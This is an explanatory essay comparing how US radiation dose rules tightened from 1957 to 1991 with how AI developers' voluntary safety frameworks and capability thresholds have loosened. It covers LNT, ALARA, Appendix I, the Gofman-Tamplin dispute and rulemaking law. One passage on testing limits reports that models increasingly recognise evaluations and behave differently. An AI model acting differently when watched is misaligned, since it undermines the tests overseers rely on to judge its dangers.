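# Why radiation rules tightened while voluntary AI safety thresholds loosened

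## What are the two kinds of rule, and what counts as tightening?

Radiation protection rules in the United States limit how much ionizing radiation workers and the public may receive from nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories. Federal agencies write these rules, which rest on a cautious assumption about doses whose effects are too small to observe. From the 1950s to 1991, the rules mostly grew stricter. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written their own cautious rules, which set levels of dangerous ability at which a company will add protections or stop. Most of these rules began as voluntary promises, and the companies have mostly weakened them in revisions.

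Both trends have exceptions. The 1991 radiation rules relaxed some limits while tightening others, and in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, proposed to drop one of the two main duties in its radiation rules. AI developers have withdrawn promises, but they have also expanded their policies to cover new risks, and some of what they once promised is now law. Comparing the two therefore requires a definition of "stricter" that fits both kinds of rule.

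### Dose and the linear assumption

Some kinds of radiation do more damage to tissue than others for the same absorbed energy, so protection bodies multiply that energy by a weighting factor. They express the resulting dose in rem or sieverts. One sievert is 100 rem, and 1 rem is 1,000 millirem. The Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president, reported in *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) that a sudden whole-body exposure equivalent to about 450 rem of X-rays may kill half the people who receive it, while one below 25 rem produces no detectable clinical effects.

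Some injuries, such as skin burns, appear only above a threshold dose, and a regulator can set a limit safely beneath it. Cancer is harder, because radiation changes the chance of the disease and nobody has established a dose below which the chance stays the same. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) fills the gap with a proportion:

added risk = dose × risk per unit dose

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose recommendations regulators draw on, supplies a value for the second term. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103 of 2007, use a nominal cancer coefficient of 5.5 percent per sievert for a whole population. Take one person who receives 1 millisievert, which is 0.1 rem, the annual limit for a member of the public that the NRC (1991) adopted:

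0.001 sievert × 0.055 per sievert = 0.000055

That is about 1 chance in 18,000. The coefficient averages over ages and both sexes and weights cancers by their severity, so the result is a planning figure, not a prediction for any particular person. Under the model, a worker who receives fifty times the dose has fifty times the added risk.

Studies cannot readily detect an extra risk of 5.5 in 100,000 when, by an estimate the NRC cites in its 2026 proposal, 20 percent of Americans will die of solid cancers. The ICRP, in a passage the NRC quotes, finds that risk among atomic bomb survivors rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays, which for X-rays and gamma rays is 100 millisieverts or 10 rem. Below that level, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. The annual limits are 50 millisieverts for workers and 1 millisievert for the public, so regulators have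 to extrapolate to doses at which the data cannot confirm the proportional relationship.

For this reason, LNT is a policy choice as well as a scientific model. When the NRC adopted its 1991 rules, it conceded that scientists had not firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer or, if they do, whether the effect is proportional to the dose. It chose the linear model anyway because it had no convincing evidence of a threshold. LNT is a conservative default, a cautious assumption that regulators use where the science is unsettled and keep until evidence justifies replacing it.

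Critics point out that cells repair damaged DNA and that the margins of error at very low doses include zero harm. The slope of the line also depends on judgment, because experts reduce the risk per unit of dose at low doses by a factor whose size they dispute. The NRC accepts all of this but finds that no alternative model has enough scientific support to use in a regulation. It also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 1 rem. Even with a threshold at 1 rem, the 5-rem worker limit would be in the range where radiation does harm.

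### Two duties: the limit and ALARA

If every dose carries some risk, no dose separates safe from unsafe, so a regulator has to decide how much risk to accept. In 1991 the NRC chose a limit for workers at which the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries without radiation. Its *Occupational dose limits for adults* sets that limit at 5 rem a year for the whole body, with separate annual limits of 15 rem for the lens of the eye and 50 rem for the skin.

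Licensees have a second duty, called ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), to reduce doses further where that is reasonable, even when everyone's dose is already within the limit. For releases from power plants, the rules also set numerical targets for this duty, called design objectives, which are below the dose limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes how the two duties worked together, with the limit as a ceiling and ALARA as pressure to stay well under it.

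In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, criticizes ALARA by comparing it to a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a further rule that drivers go as slowly as is reasonably achievable, which leaves unclear whether they should go 50, 45 or 25. The comparison is fair about the rule's vagueness. In 2021, however, the NRC explained that a licensee complies by taking reasonable measures and need not reach the lowest possible dose. The agency now argues that in practice licensees came to treat any available reduction as mandatory.

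Judging whether the rules have become stricter requires looking at ALARA as well as the dose limits. When the NRC issued its 1991 revision, it observed that few people received doses at or near the limits, and it cited the practice of ALARA in explaining why it saw no urgent need to lower the limits. Much of the protection thus came from ALARA, the vaguer duty. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the current proposal would keep the existing dose limits and LNT but remove ALARA, so a comparison of the limits alone would miss its most important change.

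### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge and manage catastrophic risk from its AI models. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or conduct research on their own.

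A framework works through if-then commitments, in which the developer applies stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required Anthropic first to check whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested in full. Two things could trigger a new round of full testing: a fourfold or greater rise in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in training efficiency, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

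In the full tests, Anthropic checks the model against its capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the model reaches this threshold, the policy requires Anthropic to make the deployed model robust against persistent attempts to misuse that ability, and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic then assesses whether its safeguards meet the standard and tests the model again to confirm that it does not need the next level of safeguards. If the required safeguards are not ready, the company promises interim measures to reduce the risk.

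The policy also requires Anthropic to act as though a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it. This clause is the closest AI equivalent of LNT, since both rules assume danger until someone can demonstrate its absence. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers showed similar caution in 2025, strengthening safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed a threshold.

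Frameworks differ in what a company does when a model crosses a threshold. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta would withhold a model at its "high" level and stop development at "critical". At its higher levels, NVIDIA would require a detailed risk assessment and then approval, first from the leader of a business unit and, at the top level, from an independent committee such as its own AI ethics committee.

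Radiation rules and AI frameworks differ most in who writes them. The NRC publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then enforces the final rule on the companies it regulates. An AI developer writes its own framework, decides whether its own tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and revises the framework itself. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's judgment of acceptable risk before a release, and no standardized external audits of compliance. A few jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, have begun to attach legal duties to this process.

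### A common scale

A rule can change in at least five ways, and the same five apply to a dose limit and to a capability threshold.

| What can change | In radiation rules | In safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Number or trigger | 5 rem a year for a worker | Ability to help novices build a weapon |
| Scope | External dose alone, or internal dose as well | Which models, and which dangers |
| Strength of the obligation | "Should" in the 1960 guides, "shall" in the regulation | "Will" for some safeguards, "expect to" for others |
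| Consequence of crossing the line | Reports to the regulator, possible enforcement | Added safeguards, a withheld release, a halt |
| Who decides | A federal agency, after public comment | The developer |

A rule tightens when its numerical limit falls or its trigger comes earlier, when it covers more, when "may" becomes "must", when the consequences of exceeding its limit become more severe, or when the decision moves away from the party it restrains. A revision that tightens a rule in some ways and loosens it in others is mixed, unless one change plainly outweighs the rest.

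The wording of an obligation is a poor guide to its strength unless one also knows who enforces it and who can change it. The Federal Radiation Council defined its 1960 guide as a dose that "should not be exceeded without careful consideration of the reasons for doing so". The wording is mild, but the NRC and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, treated the council's guidance as binding and wrote it into their regulations, according to *Regulatory Analysis for the Revision of 10 CFR Part 20* (Merwin, Maclellan and colleagues, 1988). A firm "will" in a voluntary framework can be weaker than that "should", because the company can rewrite its own promise.

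The 1991 radiation revision shows that a rule can tighten in some respects and loosen in others. Under the old rules, Merwin and colleagues explain, some workers could legally receive 12 rem a year from sources outside the body, and radioactive material they had inhaled or swallowed did not count toward the whole-body dose. The revision put both kinds of exposure under a single limit of 5 rem, which lowered the number and widened the scope. It also updated the intake limits for individual substances, which had been too high for most substances that emit alpha particles, such as plutonium, and too low for most others, often by a factor of about ten. The new limits therefore permitted less of the first group and more of the second. The revision was still a tightening overall, though a manufacturer that handled only the second group might have found it looser.

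A rule can loosen even when its numerical limit stays the same. In *Revision of the Skin Dose Limit* (2001), the NRC proposed to keep the skin limit at 50 rem but average the dose over the 10 most exposed square centimeters instead of over one, and it acknowledged that this would make the limit less restrictive. Suppose a speck of radioactive material delivers 300 rem to one square centimeter and nothing to the skin around it. The old method gives a dose of 300 rem, six times the limit, while the new one gives 30 rem, which is within the limit.

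OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework widened the scope by adding autonomous replication to the dangers the company studies. It also introduced a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A company can also add a danger to its list without committing to safeguards against it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included cyberattacks among the capabilities the company would investigate, but set no threshold for them and specified no safeguards that crossing one would require.

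### What the comparison cannot carry

Radiation dose is a physical quantity. A worker can wear a dosimeter, and an inspector can compare the recorded dose with the limit. The weighting factors behind the rem are conventions, but everyone uses the same ones. No instrument measures an AI model's ability to help build a weapon, so developers infer it from tests. Bengio and colleagues describe several problems with those tests: models increasingly recognize that they are being evaluated and behave differently, test conditions differ from real use, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not show that it is absent. AI safety frameworks also typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that nuclear and aviation regulators use. A radiation regulator knows the dose fairly well but is unsure of the harm, whereas an AI developer is unsure of both the model's ability and the harm it could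 cause. Some changes to AI thresholds may therefore reflect better measurement or a clearer idea of what to measure, and a reader who compares only the old and new wording could mistake them for retreats.

The harms also differ. Dose limits and ALARA deal mainly with routine exposure, which adds a small statistical risk for each of many people every year. If a regulator sets a limit somewhat too high, the model predicts somewhat more cancer, and there is time to correct the limit. Safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, where a single misjudged release could do most of the damage and years without an incident would not reveal the mistake beforehand. The closer nuclear counterpart would be the rules on reactor accidents, a subject the Federal Radiation Council expressly left out of its 1960 guides. The history of dose limits can therefore serve as evidence about how institutions keep or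 abandon a cautious rule, but it helps little in deciding how cautious an AI threshold should be.

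## How did radiation rules tighten between 1957 and 1991, and who pushed?

The first federal regulation on radiation exposure at licensed nuclear facilities took effect in 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued it, and had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975. The limit for workers fell by two-thirds within four years, to 5 rem a year, and stayed there. Limits for the public fell later and further, and by the mid-1970s power plants also had design targets of about a hundredth of the old public limit.

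| Year | Rule | What it set |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | First AEC regulation (10 CFR Part 20) | 0.3 rem a week for workers, about 15 rem a year |
| 1960 | Federal Radiation Council guides | 500 millirem a year for any member of the public, and an average of 170 across a population |
| 1961 | Revised AEC regulation | An average of 5 rem a year for workers, and 500 millirem for a person outside the plant boundary |
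| 1970 | "As low as practicable" rule | No number, but a duty to keep releases from power reactors as low as practicable |
| 1971 | Proposed design objectives | 5 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases, for all the reactors on a site |
| 1975 | Adopted design objectives (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix I) | 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases, for each reactor |
| 1977 | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) standard for the uranium fuel cycle | 25 millirem a year to the whole body, 75 to the thyroid |
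| 1991 | Revised NRC regulation | 5 rem a year for workers, now including internal dose, and 100 millirem for the public |

The 5 rem of 1961 was an average over a working life, which explains the 12-rem years that remained legal until 1991.

### Fallout and the first limits for the public

In the 1950s, American, Soviet and British hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive fallout over populated areas far from the test sites, and scientists disagreed sharply about how dangerous it was. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992), the NRC's historian, credits that dispute with prompting two expert bodies, the ICRP and its American counterpart, the National Committee on Radiation Protection, to tighten their recommendations. Both lowered their limit for workers and, for the first time, recommended one for the public. Neither had legal power, but the AEC copied the American committee's limits into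 its regulations.

Congress held hearings on fallout in 1957 and again in 1959, the year it created the Federal Radiation Council. In its 1960 guides, the council called for "every effort" to keep doses "as far below this guide as practicable", an instruction that later mattered more than the numbers.

The numbers themselves were partly conventions. Having settled on 5 rem a year for workers, the experts "rather arbitrarily", in Walker's phrase, gave individual members of the public a tenth of it. The population average of 170 millirem had a more particular origin. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* (2023), traces it to a National Academy of Sciences panel on genetics, which advised in 1956 that people should receive no more than 10 rem from man-made sources over a 30-year generation. The panel assumed that medicine already used up about half of that:

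5 rem ÷ 30 years = 0.17 rem, or 170 millirem, a year

Lieberman, who ran the EPA's radiation programs, describes a second use for the 170-millirem figure in *Ionizing-radiation standards for population* (1971). If a well-chosen sample of people averages less than 170 millirem, its most exposed member should stay under 500. He calls the agreement between the two figures accidental. Either way, the experts had not derived 170 millirem from an estimate of cancer risk, though critics later attacked it as a cancer risk.

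The new worker limit was easy to meet. Walker reports that among more than 150,000 employees with AEC contractor records in 1959 and 1960, 94.5 percent received less than 1 rem a year and 99.9 percent received less than 5 rem.

### Minnesota sets its own limit

The public largely stopped paying attention to fallout after a 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Low-level radiation became a political issue again in Minnesota, where Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi upstream of Minneapolis and St. Paul. Residents worried about their drinking water. The AEC's director of regulation told Senator Walter Mondale, who had inquired, that a survey of all fourteen operating nuclear plants had found the previous year's liquid releases to be only a small fraction of the permitted concentrations (Price 1968).

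He meant this as reassurance, but it raised the question of why the limits were so high. At a 1969 hearing, Craig Hosmer, a congressman friendly to the AEC, asked the commissioners why they could not tighten the standards if the margin was so large. According to Walker, Hosmer never got a satisfactory answer.

Minnesota's pollution control agency hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a former Public Health Service official, to advise it. In his report of January 1969, he wrote that he thought existing standards were quite cautious and found that people tended to exaggerate radiation's dangers compared with those of other pollutants. But he also thought the state could reduce the remaining risk without making unreasonable demands on the industry. He recommended limits for the Monticello plant that would cut the allowable dose to 2 or 3 percent of what the AEC permitted.

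Northern States expected its radioactive releases to be no more than 1 percent of the AEC's limits, so it could ordinarily have met Tsivoglou's figures. It objected because the concentration of radioactivity would rise when the river ran low, and an absolute legal limit might then force it to shut the plant down.

The state wrote his limits into the plant's discharge permit in May 1969. The AEC claimed exclusive authority over reactor safety and feared that other states would copy Minnesota, so it asked the Justice Department to support Northern States in court. The Nixon White House favored states' rights and did not want the federal government to join a suit against them. Northern States sued without federal help in August 1969. Six months later, anxious to start the nearly finished plant, it agreed to comply with the state's limits while the case went on.

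In December 1970 a federal district court ruled for the company, relying mainly on a 1959 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. The judge made clear that he was not weighing the merits of the two standards. An appeals court upheld the ruling two to one, and the Supreme Court affirmed the result without a full review.

The AEC thus kept its sole authority to set the radiation limit, but it had lost support. The National Governors' Conference had voted unanimously for the states' right to set radiation standards, seven states had filed briefs supporting Minnesota, and the *New York Times* had endorsed Minnesota's position. The lawsuit did not settle whether the AEC's limit was low enough.

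### Gofman and Tamplin's arithmetic

John Gofman, a chemist and physician, directed biomedical research at the AEC-funded Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group under him. In 1969 Tamplin reviewed a claim by the physicist Ernest Sternglass that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin estimated at most about 4,000 deaths. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but disputed his estimate and urged him to publish it separately in a technical journal. He refused. Soon afterwards a leading opponent of the Monticello plant arranged for him to speak at two public meetings on nuclear power.

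That October, Gofman and Tamplin asked what would happen if everyone in the United States received the permitted average of 0.17 rem a year. According to Calabrese, they assumed that each rem raises a person's annual risk of cancer by 1 percent of its normal value, and that the normal rate was 280 cases a year per 100,000 people.

0.17 rem × 30 years ≈ 5 rem

5 rem × 1 percent per rem = 5 percent

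5 percent × 280 per 100,000 = 14 extra cases per 100,000 each year

For the roughly 100 million Americans over 30, that came to 14,000 cases a year. Gofman and Tamplin added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive, for a total of 16,000. Walker gives the total in their paper as 17,000. Gofman and Tamplin later doubled the assumed risk per rem and arrived at 32,000. At first they wanted the permitted dose cut at least tenfold, and later to zero.

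Their estimate is easier to compare with others as a population dose, the sum of the doses that everyone receives, in person-rem (then called man-rem). Lieberman's figures for natural background radiation imply a population of about 208 million in 1970. At 0.17 rem each, the total would be about 35 million person-rem a year. He also estimates the dose that nuclear power actually delivered to the whole country that year, which was about 400 person-rem. The number of cancers from either dose depends on the risk coefficient:

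| Risk coefficient | Cancers a year if everyone received 0.17 rem | Cancers a year from nuclear power's actual 1970 dose |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP's upper estimate at the time, 1 per 7,000 person-rem | 5,000 | 0.06 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, first estimate | 16,000 | 0.2 |
| Gofman and Tamplin, revised | 32,000 | 0.4 |
| ICRP's present coefficient, 5.5 percent per sievert | 19,000 | 0.2 |

Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate of the risk per rem was about three times the ICRP's upper estimate at the time. It does not look excessive now, since the ICRP's present coefficient gives a slightly higher total. That comparison is rough because the present coefficient is weighted for severity. The dose they assumed was far less realistic, at nearly 90,000 times what nuclear plants delivered in 1970. At the actual dose, even the revised coefficient gives less than one cancer every two years.

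The AEC's staff objected that Gofman and Tamplin had no new data and that other experts had found a lower risk in the same data. The staff also said the two had extrapolated from large doses received all at once, while the evidence suggested, but did not prove, that the same dose did less harm when spread over years. They added that the whole population could not receive anything close to the limit, because the limit applied at a plant's boundary and releases thin out with distance. Victor Bond of Brookhaven National Laboratory said the estimate assumed a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population".

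Some critics of the estimates had no stake in defending the AEC. Calabrese, a strong critic of LNT, cites the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who found them "highly implausible", and a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, who thought they were ten times too high even under the assumptions used to produce them. Yet Lederberg also advised the AEC to keep each member of the public's exposure below 10 millirem a year, a fiftieth of the legal limit.

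Gofman and Tamplin conceded that nobody was receiving the dose in their calculation, but complained that the rules allowed it. The AEC's best objection was that plants could never bring the population near 170 millirem. This did little to defend the limit, because if it was true, the industry did not need a limit that high.

The laboratory punished the two men, which made them more credible. A manager pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper, and in 1970 the laboratory transferred eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff members, blaming budget cuts. Walker concludes that the transfers were retaliation, though he also faults Gofman and Tamplin for presenting disputable assumptions as fact and for abusing anyone who disagreed.

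In January 1970 Robert Finch, chairman of the Federal Radiation Council, responded to Gofman and Tamplin's claims by promising a review of the science, which the council commissioned from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee reported in 1972. It endorsed Gofman and Tamplin's linear method, recommending LNT for estimating cancer risk. It calculated that 170 millirem a year to the whole population would eventually cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year. Its best estimate, about 6,000, was well below theirs, but it agreed that the 170-millirem guide was unnecessarily high, because society could have the benefits of radiation at much lower doses.

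### How the AEC came to adopt numbers

The AEC's regulatory staff had begun proposing stricter rules in July 1968, before either controversy became national. Their modest first draft would have applied the 170-millirem average to population groups and stated the principle that releases should be as low as practicable. In March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou's report, the staff proposed cutting the permitted radioactivity in water releases to 1 percent of the existing level, and a later draft cut the permitted radioactivity in gas releases to 10 percent. The staff argued that operating experience showed plants could comply without great difficulty or expense.

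Commissioner Theos Thompson, a nuclear engineer, led the opposition. He said that nobody had shown harm at the existing limits and that plants needed a margin to keep running through a temporary fault. He also expected strict limits for power reactors to spread to the AEC's other work. The draft did not cover the divisions that made plutonium for weapons, developed naval reactors and planned to dig canals with nuclear explosives, but they too feared pressure to apply it to every nuclear operation. In October 1969 the commissioners rejected the draft's numerical limits and kept only the phrase "as low as practicable".

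Four months later, in February 1970, the same commissioners reversed themselves. With only Thompson dissenting, they approved numerical design objectives of 1 to 2 percent of the limits for water and 3 to 6 percent for gases. The AEC's outside safety advisers had criticized the phrase as unclear, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had changed his mind. Walker gives most weight to the growing public attacks on the AEC's standards. The timing supports his view, because the staff's technical case had already failed the previous autumn.

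The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress and had spent months defending the agency's standards, then stopped the change. Its aides warned that objectives would become requirements, and one complained that the AEC could never make a new regulation less conservative after releasing it for public comment. Chet Holifield, the committee's chairman, told Seaborg that he would stop supporting the AEC in Congress if it went ahead. The AEC removed the numbers and in March 1970 announced a rule that required only that releases be as low as practicable.

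Public comments on the draft revived the idea of numerical limits. Of the eighty responses, twenty-five asked the AEC to define the phrase numerically, and nineteen of those came from nuclear utilities and manufacturers. Westinghouse, which built reactors, predicted that vague wording would leave designers guessing, cause disputes with regulators and lengthen licensing. Many in the industry preferred a strict number they could design to over an open-ended duty, even though their allies in Congress had blocked numerical limits.

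In March 1971 the staff proposed about 5 millirem a year, 1 percent of the limit for an individual. Holifield again threatened to withdraw his support, and several utility executives complained that the AEC had "capitulated" to Gofman and Tamplin, but this time the commissioners went ahead. They had a new rival in the EPA, founded in December 1970. It had taken over the Federal Radiation Council's duties and the AEC's power to set exposure limits for the general population. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, wanted to announce a reduction first to establish his agency's credibility. Seaborg wanted the AEC to publish first because it had started earlier and would look bad if it deferred. The AEC published its proposal in June 1971.

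### The Appendix I hearing

In January 1972 the AEC began a formal hearing on its proposed design objectives before a three-member board. The main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, a group of utilities, a coalition called the Consolidated National Intervenors, General Electric and the State of Minnesota. Minnesota had lost the power to set its own targets, but by taking part it helped to shape the federal ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had replaced the AEC by the time of the decision, and its *Opinion of the Commission* (1975) describes 25 days of hearings, 4,172 pages of transcript and thousands of pages of written testimony. The proceeding stopped for a year and a half while the staff prepared an environmental impact statement.

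The participants generally agreed that "as low as practicable" needed numbers. They disagreed about whether plants could meet the proposed numbers and about the costs and benefits of compliance. The evidence on feasibility led the NRC to raise several of the numbers.

| Annual dose to a person outside the plant, in millirem | Proposed in 1971, for a whole site | Adopted in 1975, for each reactor |
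|---|---|---|
| Whole body, from liquids | 5 | 3 |
| Any organ, from liquids | 5 | 10 |
| Whole body, from gases | 5 | 5 |
| Skin, from gases | 5 | 15 |
| Any organ, from airborne iodine and particles | 5 | 15 |

The record showed that designers could not practicably hold doses to 5 millirem for the skin or for radioactive iodine, which settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid. The final rule also applied to each reactor instead of the whole site, so gases from a site with three reactors could give a neighbor up to 15 millirem a year to the whole body, compared with 5 under the 1971 proposal. The NRC expected actual doses to be lower because reactors on one site can share treatment equipment. The final rule was looser than the proposal in most respects but still far stricter than the 500-millirem limit.

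The NRC also added a cost test. Once a plant met the targets for individuals, it had to keep adding treatment equipment, the most cost-effective first, as long as the reduction in dose to people within 50 miles was worth more than the equipment cost. The test required a dollar value for each person-rem avoided. Published values ran from about $10 to $980, and one participant had proposed $1,000 to be slightly more cautious than the highest of them. The NRC found no consensus in the record and adopted $1,000 "purely as an interim measure" until it could hold another hearing. A company could argue for a lower figure in its own case.

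Suppose a filter costs $5,000 a year to own and run. At $1,000 per person-rem, the plant must install it if it reduces the surrounding population's dose by 8 person-rem a year, a reduction worth $8,000, but need not if it saves only 3 person-rem. The price could justify little spending while doses were so low. The 400 person-rem that nuclear power delivered in 1970 were worth $400,000 nationwide.

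The design objectives also allowed for days of unusually high releases, the problem that had worried Northern States. If the dose from one quarter's releases exceeded half the annual objective, the operator had to find the cause, begin to correct it and report to the NRC within 30 days. It could keep generating power in the meantime.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stressed that the new figures were "not radiation protection standards", which remained unchanged in Part 20. The design objectives only expressed in numbers what "as low as practicable" meant for light-water reactors, the type that American utilities were building. A company that met them had shown conclusively that it complied with that duty, and a company that missed them could still try to justify a different design. The distinction let the NRC demand doses of about 1 percent of the legal limit without conceding that higher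 doses within the limit were dangerous. Critics of the 1971 proposal had doubted that people would keep the design objectives separate from the safety limits. The standards committee of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection, warned that such strict criteria would make people disbelieve any higher limit.

### Cheap cuts, and a limit that stayed at 5 rem

The early tightening cost little, mainly because regulators based it on what plants were already doing. Price told reporters in 1971 that the AEC thought its new proposal was both right and "technologically and economically feasible", and Walker finds that operating plants were generally meeting it already. When Westinghouse offered a design with almost no routine releases, utilities showed little interest. A late 1970 survey found that only about a quarter of the companies building reactors were considering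 such designs, and that companies were allocating much more money to cooling waste water and to appearances.

Much of this evidence consists of statements by the AEC and the industry, and little comes from audited accounts. Some companies did complain of costly maintenance. But the way the rule was made supports the same conclusion. The NRC's definition of "practicable" took account of technology and cost, the NRC raised the figures that plants could not meet, and the weapons and naval programs, whose managers had protested most strongly, remained outside the rule.

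The NRC's design objectives were only targets, and people living near nuclear plants had no binding limit close to them until 1977. That year's EPA standard allowed 25 millirem a year to the whole body from all uranium fuel cycle operations combined, a twentieth of the old 500-millirem limit. Two years earlier, the NRC had promised to change its objectives if they proved incompatible with whatever the EPA decided.

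Protest had less influence on the 1991 revision, which followed recommendations that the ICRP had issued in 1977 and, for workers, federal guidance that President Reagan approved in 1987. The revision cut the general limit for a member of the public from 500 millirem, which the AEC had adopted 30 years earlier, to 100.

Workers gained less than the public did. The NRC's 1991 rule ended the averaging and counted internal dose toward the limit, but it kept the annual limit at 5 rem, where it had been since 1961. In 1990 the ICRP had recommended that workers average no more than 2 rem a year over five years. The campaigns of 1969 to 1971 had concerned people outside the plant fence, and Appendix I did not apply to anyone inside it.

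## Why was it hard to relax a radiation rule once adopted?

Neither the AEC nor the NRC has ever raised the general whole-body dose limit for workers or the public. One reason is that changing a federal rule is slow and public, and opponents can challenge the result in court. But tightening a rule requires the same steps, and after 1991 the NRC turned down several chances to do so.

### From proposal to court

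The basic steps for changing a rule come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. At the NRC, the staff first writes a regulatory basis, which the NRC (2016) describes as a detailed analysis of why a rule should change and on what scientific and legal grounds. If the commissioners approve, the agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites public comments. It has to answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. If readers of the proposal could not have anticipated the final rule, the agency has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Opponents then have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to strike the rule down. A majority of the commissioners can end a proposal at any stage.

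A court will set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means the agency ignored something important or gave reasons that do not fit its evidence. A case about cars settled whether the same test applied when an agency repealed a rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, which passengers do not have to fasten themselves. It repealed the order in 1981, before carmakers had to comply. The department had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99 percent, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The department no longer expected enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion.

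The car industry argued that judges should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to regulate in the first place. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). It held that a repeal must pass the same test as an adoption, and that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for reversing itself. The Transportation Department had never considered simply requiring airbags, so the Court sent the matter back. According to a Justice Department brief, the Transportation Department then adopted a new requirement and phased it in from September 1986.

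This protection has limits. The Supreme Court called its review narrow and accepted that an agency might find a repeal easier to justify, since repeals often save money. In a partial dissent that Pierce (2026) discusses, four justices went further and thought that a new administration could reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, although it must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts should defer heavily to agencies on such questions, even though judges have interpreted statutes for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024). Procedure had not kept the car rule stable either. Over about 60 official notices, the department had imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrawn it, restored it and withdrawn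 it again.

Courts are more lenient when an agency declines to change a rule than when it repeals one, so an agency under pressure from both sides can usually protect itself by leaving the rule alone. This made it easier for the NRC to keep a 5-rem worker limit than to raise it to 10 rem or lower it to 2.

### What hearings gave opponents

Opponents of nuclear power could also fight individual plants. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and then a license to run it. Opponents could seek a hearing at both stages, and a delay at the second left the utility with a nearly finished plant that earned nothing. Under NRC procedures, participants in these hearings generally cannot challenge a regulation itself, but they can dispute whether a plant complies with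 it. Compliance with a vague duty is easier to dispute than compliance with a number, which gave utilities another reason to prefer numerical design objectives like those in Appendix I.

Opponents gained more from the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required every federal agency to study the environmental effects of its major decisions. The AEC complied slowly and narrowly. Its hearing boards could ignore environmental questions that no participant had raised, and for certain effects they had to accept other agencies' certificates instead of weighing the effects themselves. For plants already under construction, the AEC put off environmental review until the owner applied to operate them, when changing the design would cost the most.

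The D.C. Circuit struck down these rules. It told the boards to examine environmental effects whether or not anyone raised them, because it was "unrealistic to assume that there will always be an intervenor" with enough money and information to raise them. It also held that courts could enforce the act's procedural requirements even when compliance caused delay and expense, but that judges probably could not overturn an agency's final choice unless the agency had weighed costs and benefits arbitrarily. Opponents could therefore use a missing analysis to stop a license, but not to make a court choose a safer plant.

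The act covers major rules as well as licenses, and it can delay stricter rules too, as it did the Appendix I design objectives.

### Scientific advice from outside the industry

Anyone who wanted weaker radiation rules also had to answer several expert bodies that the nuclear industry did not control, including the ICRP, its American counterpart the NCRP (now the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements) and the National Academy of Sciences. The NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) describes the agency's long-standing practice of giving these bodies' recommendations significant weight. The agency does not simply follow them, and it pays for some of their work, including part of the Academy's 2006 report on low doses and a 2018 review by the NCRP.

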